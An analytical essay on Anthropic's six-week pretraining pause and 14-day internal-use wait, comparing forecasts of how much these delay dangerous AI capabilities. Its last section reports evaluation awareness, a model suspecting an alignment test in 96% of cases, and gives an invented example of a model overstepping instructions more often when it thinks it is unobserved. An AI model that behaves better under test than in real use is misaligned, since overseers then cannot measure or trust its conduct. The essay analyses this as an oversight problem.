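*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would mainly give the company time to protect its model weights better and improve the next model's alignment.

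In effect, Anthropic's safeguards had fallen behind its plans, and it stopped part of its work until they caught up. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy had promised something close to this, but Anthropic dropped the promise in February because it didn't want to be bound to act alone. This time it stopped voluntarily, and alone. That gives Anthropic flexibility, but outsiders have no text they can use to check whether the conditions for restarting have been met, or whether six weeks was enough.

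The 14-day wait addresses a pressure that earlier safety rules mostly didn't address, which is to gain an advantage by using a model internally before selling it. OpenAI's engineers, for example, used GPT-5.3-Codex to speed up their own work before the company sold it. Rules that apply only at launch don't limit this advantage. Under the new rule, Anthropic gives up a little of it with each model, though its staff can still use the model for safety research during the wait.

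Amodei argues that such steps can spread through what he calls a race to the top. When recruits say they joined because of a responsible practice, he tells them to let the companies they turned down know, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real". His account is plausible for practices that attract staff with little sacrifice, such as publishing research, but less plausible for a delay that loses a company market share. He also has an obvious interest in believing that Anthropic's presence at the front makes its rivals safer.

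### How much time the delays buy

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effect of the six-week delay to pretraining for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods with existing models during the delay, and then start the big run with better methods than they would have had in November.

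*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to study the wait before internal use. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) Amodei had proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for all frontier companies.

| Measure | Estimated postponement | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities: 2–3 days | Lifland |
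| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence: 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence: 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months | Lifland |

A repeated wait delays progress more than a single one because it slows each generation of models. A 14-day wait for each of six generations could add at most 84 days if nothing else changed. The modelled delay is smaller because, as Gould and Bostock explain, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but both come from the same model of AI progress and would share its mistakes. Lifland also assumed that the wait would apply throughout the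 period of rapid progress, whereas Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He had compared Amodei's September proposals to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he now thought 85 was a more accurate figure than 50. Lifland was more positive about the 14-day wait, partly because it lets a lab practise the technique before it needs a longer wait.

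The estimate of two or three days is a fair measure of how much longer the world has to prepare, but it doesn't measure whether the delay achieves its purpose. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay may be worthwhile even if dangerous models arrive almost as soon as before. The estimate also reflects little of the competitive harm to Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a lab is three months ahead, six weeks is nearly half its lead. The delay can therefore set the company back significantly while making little difference to everyone else, which makes it a poor choice unless other labs join in.

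### November's launches and the models that suspect a test

Anthropic announced its pause on general releases three weeks after releasing a new flagship, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra the same month, and the research group Epoch AI found that the two models scored about the same on its combined index of benchmarks. Anthropic's previous Fable models had come out 84 and 69 days apart. At the shorter interval, the next one would have come out in mid-January, so customers will notice the pause only if it lasts beyond then. Anthropic could also still make restricted releases, like that of Claude Mythos Preview in April, because the pause covers only general ones.

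The delay to pretraining is the more convincing sacrifice because it affects the model that will have to compete with OpenAI's next release. In the autumn, both labs were cautious mostly about models that customers had never seen, and they competed with their finished models as before.

Extra testing time before a launch helps only if the tests can detect problems, and some no longer can. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use.

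Suppose a model oversteps its instructions in 1% of tasks when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't (these rates are invented). If it suspects a test in 96% of test tasks, the lab will measure a rate of about 1.4%. If it suspects a test in only 20% of real tasks, the rate in customers' work will be 8.2%. Testing for six weeks instead of two would make the lab's 1.4% estimate more precise, but it wouldn't reveal the higher rate. To find that, the lab would have to make its tests nearly indistinguishable from real work, or study what the model does in real work before many people depend on it.
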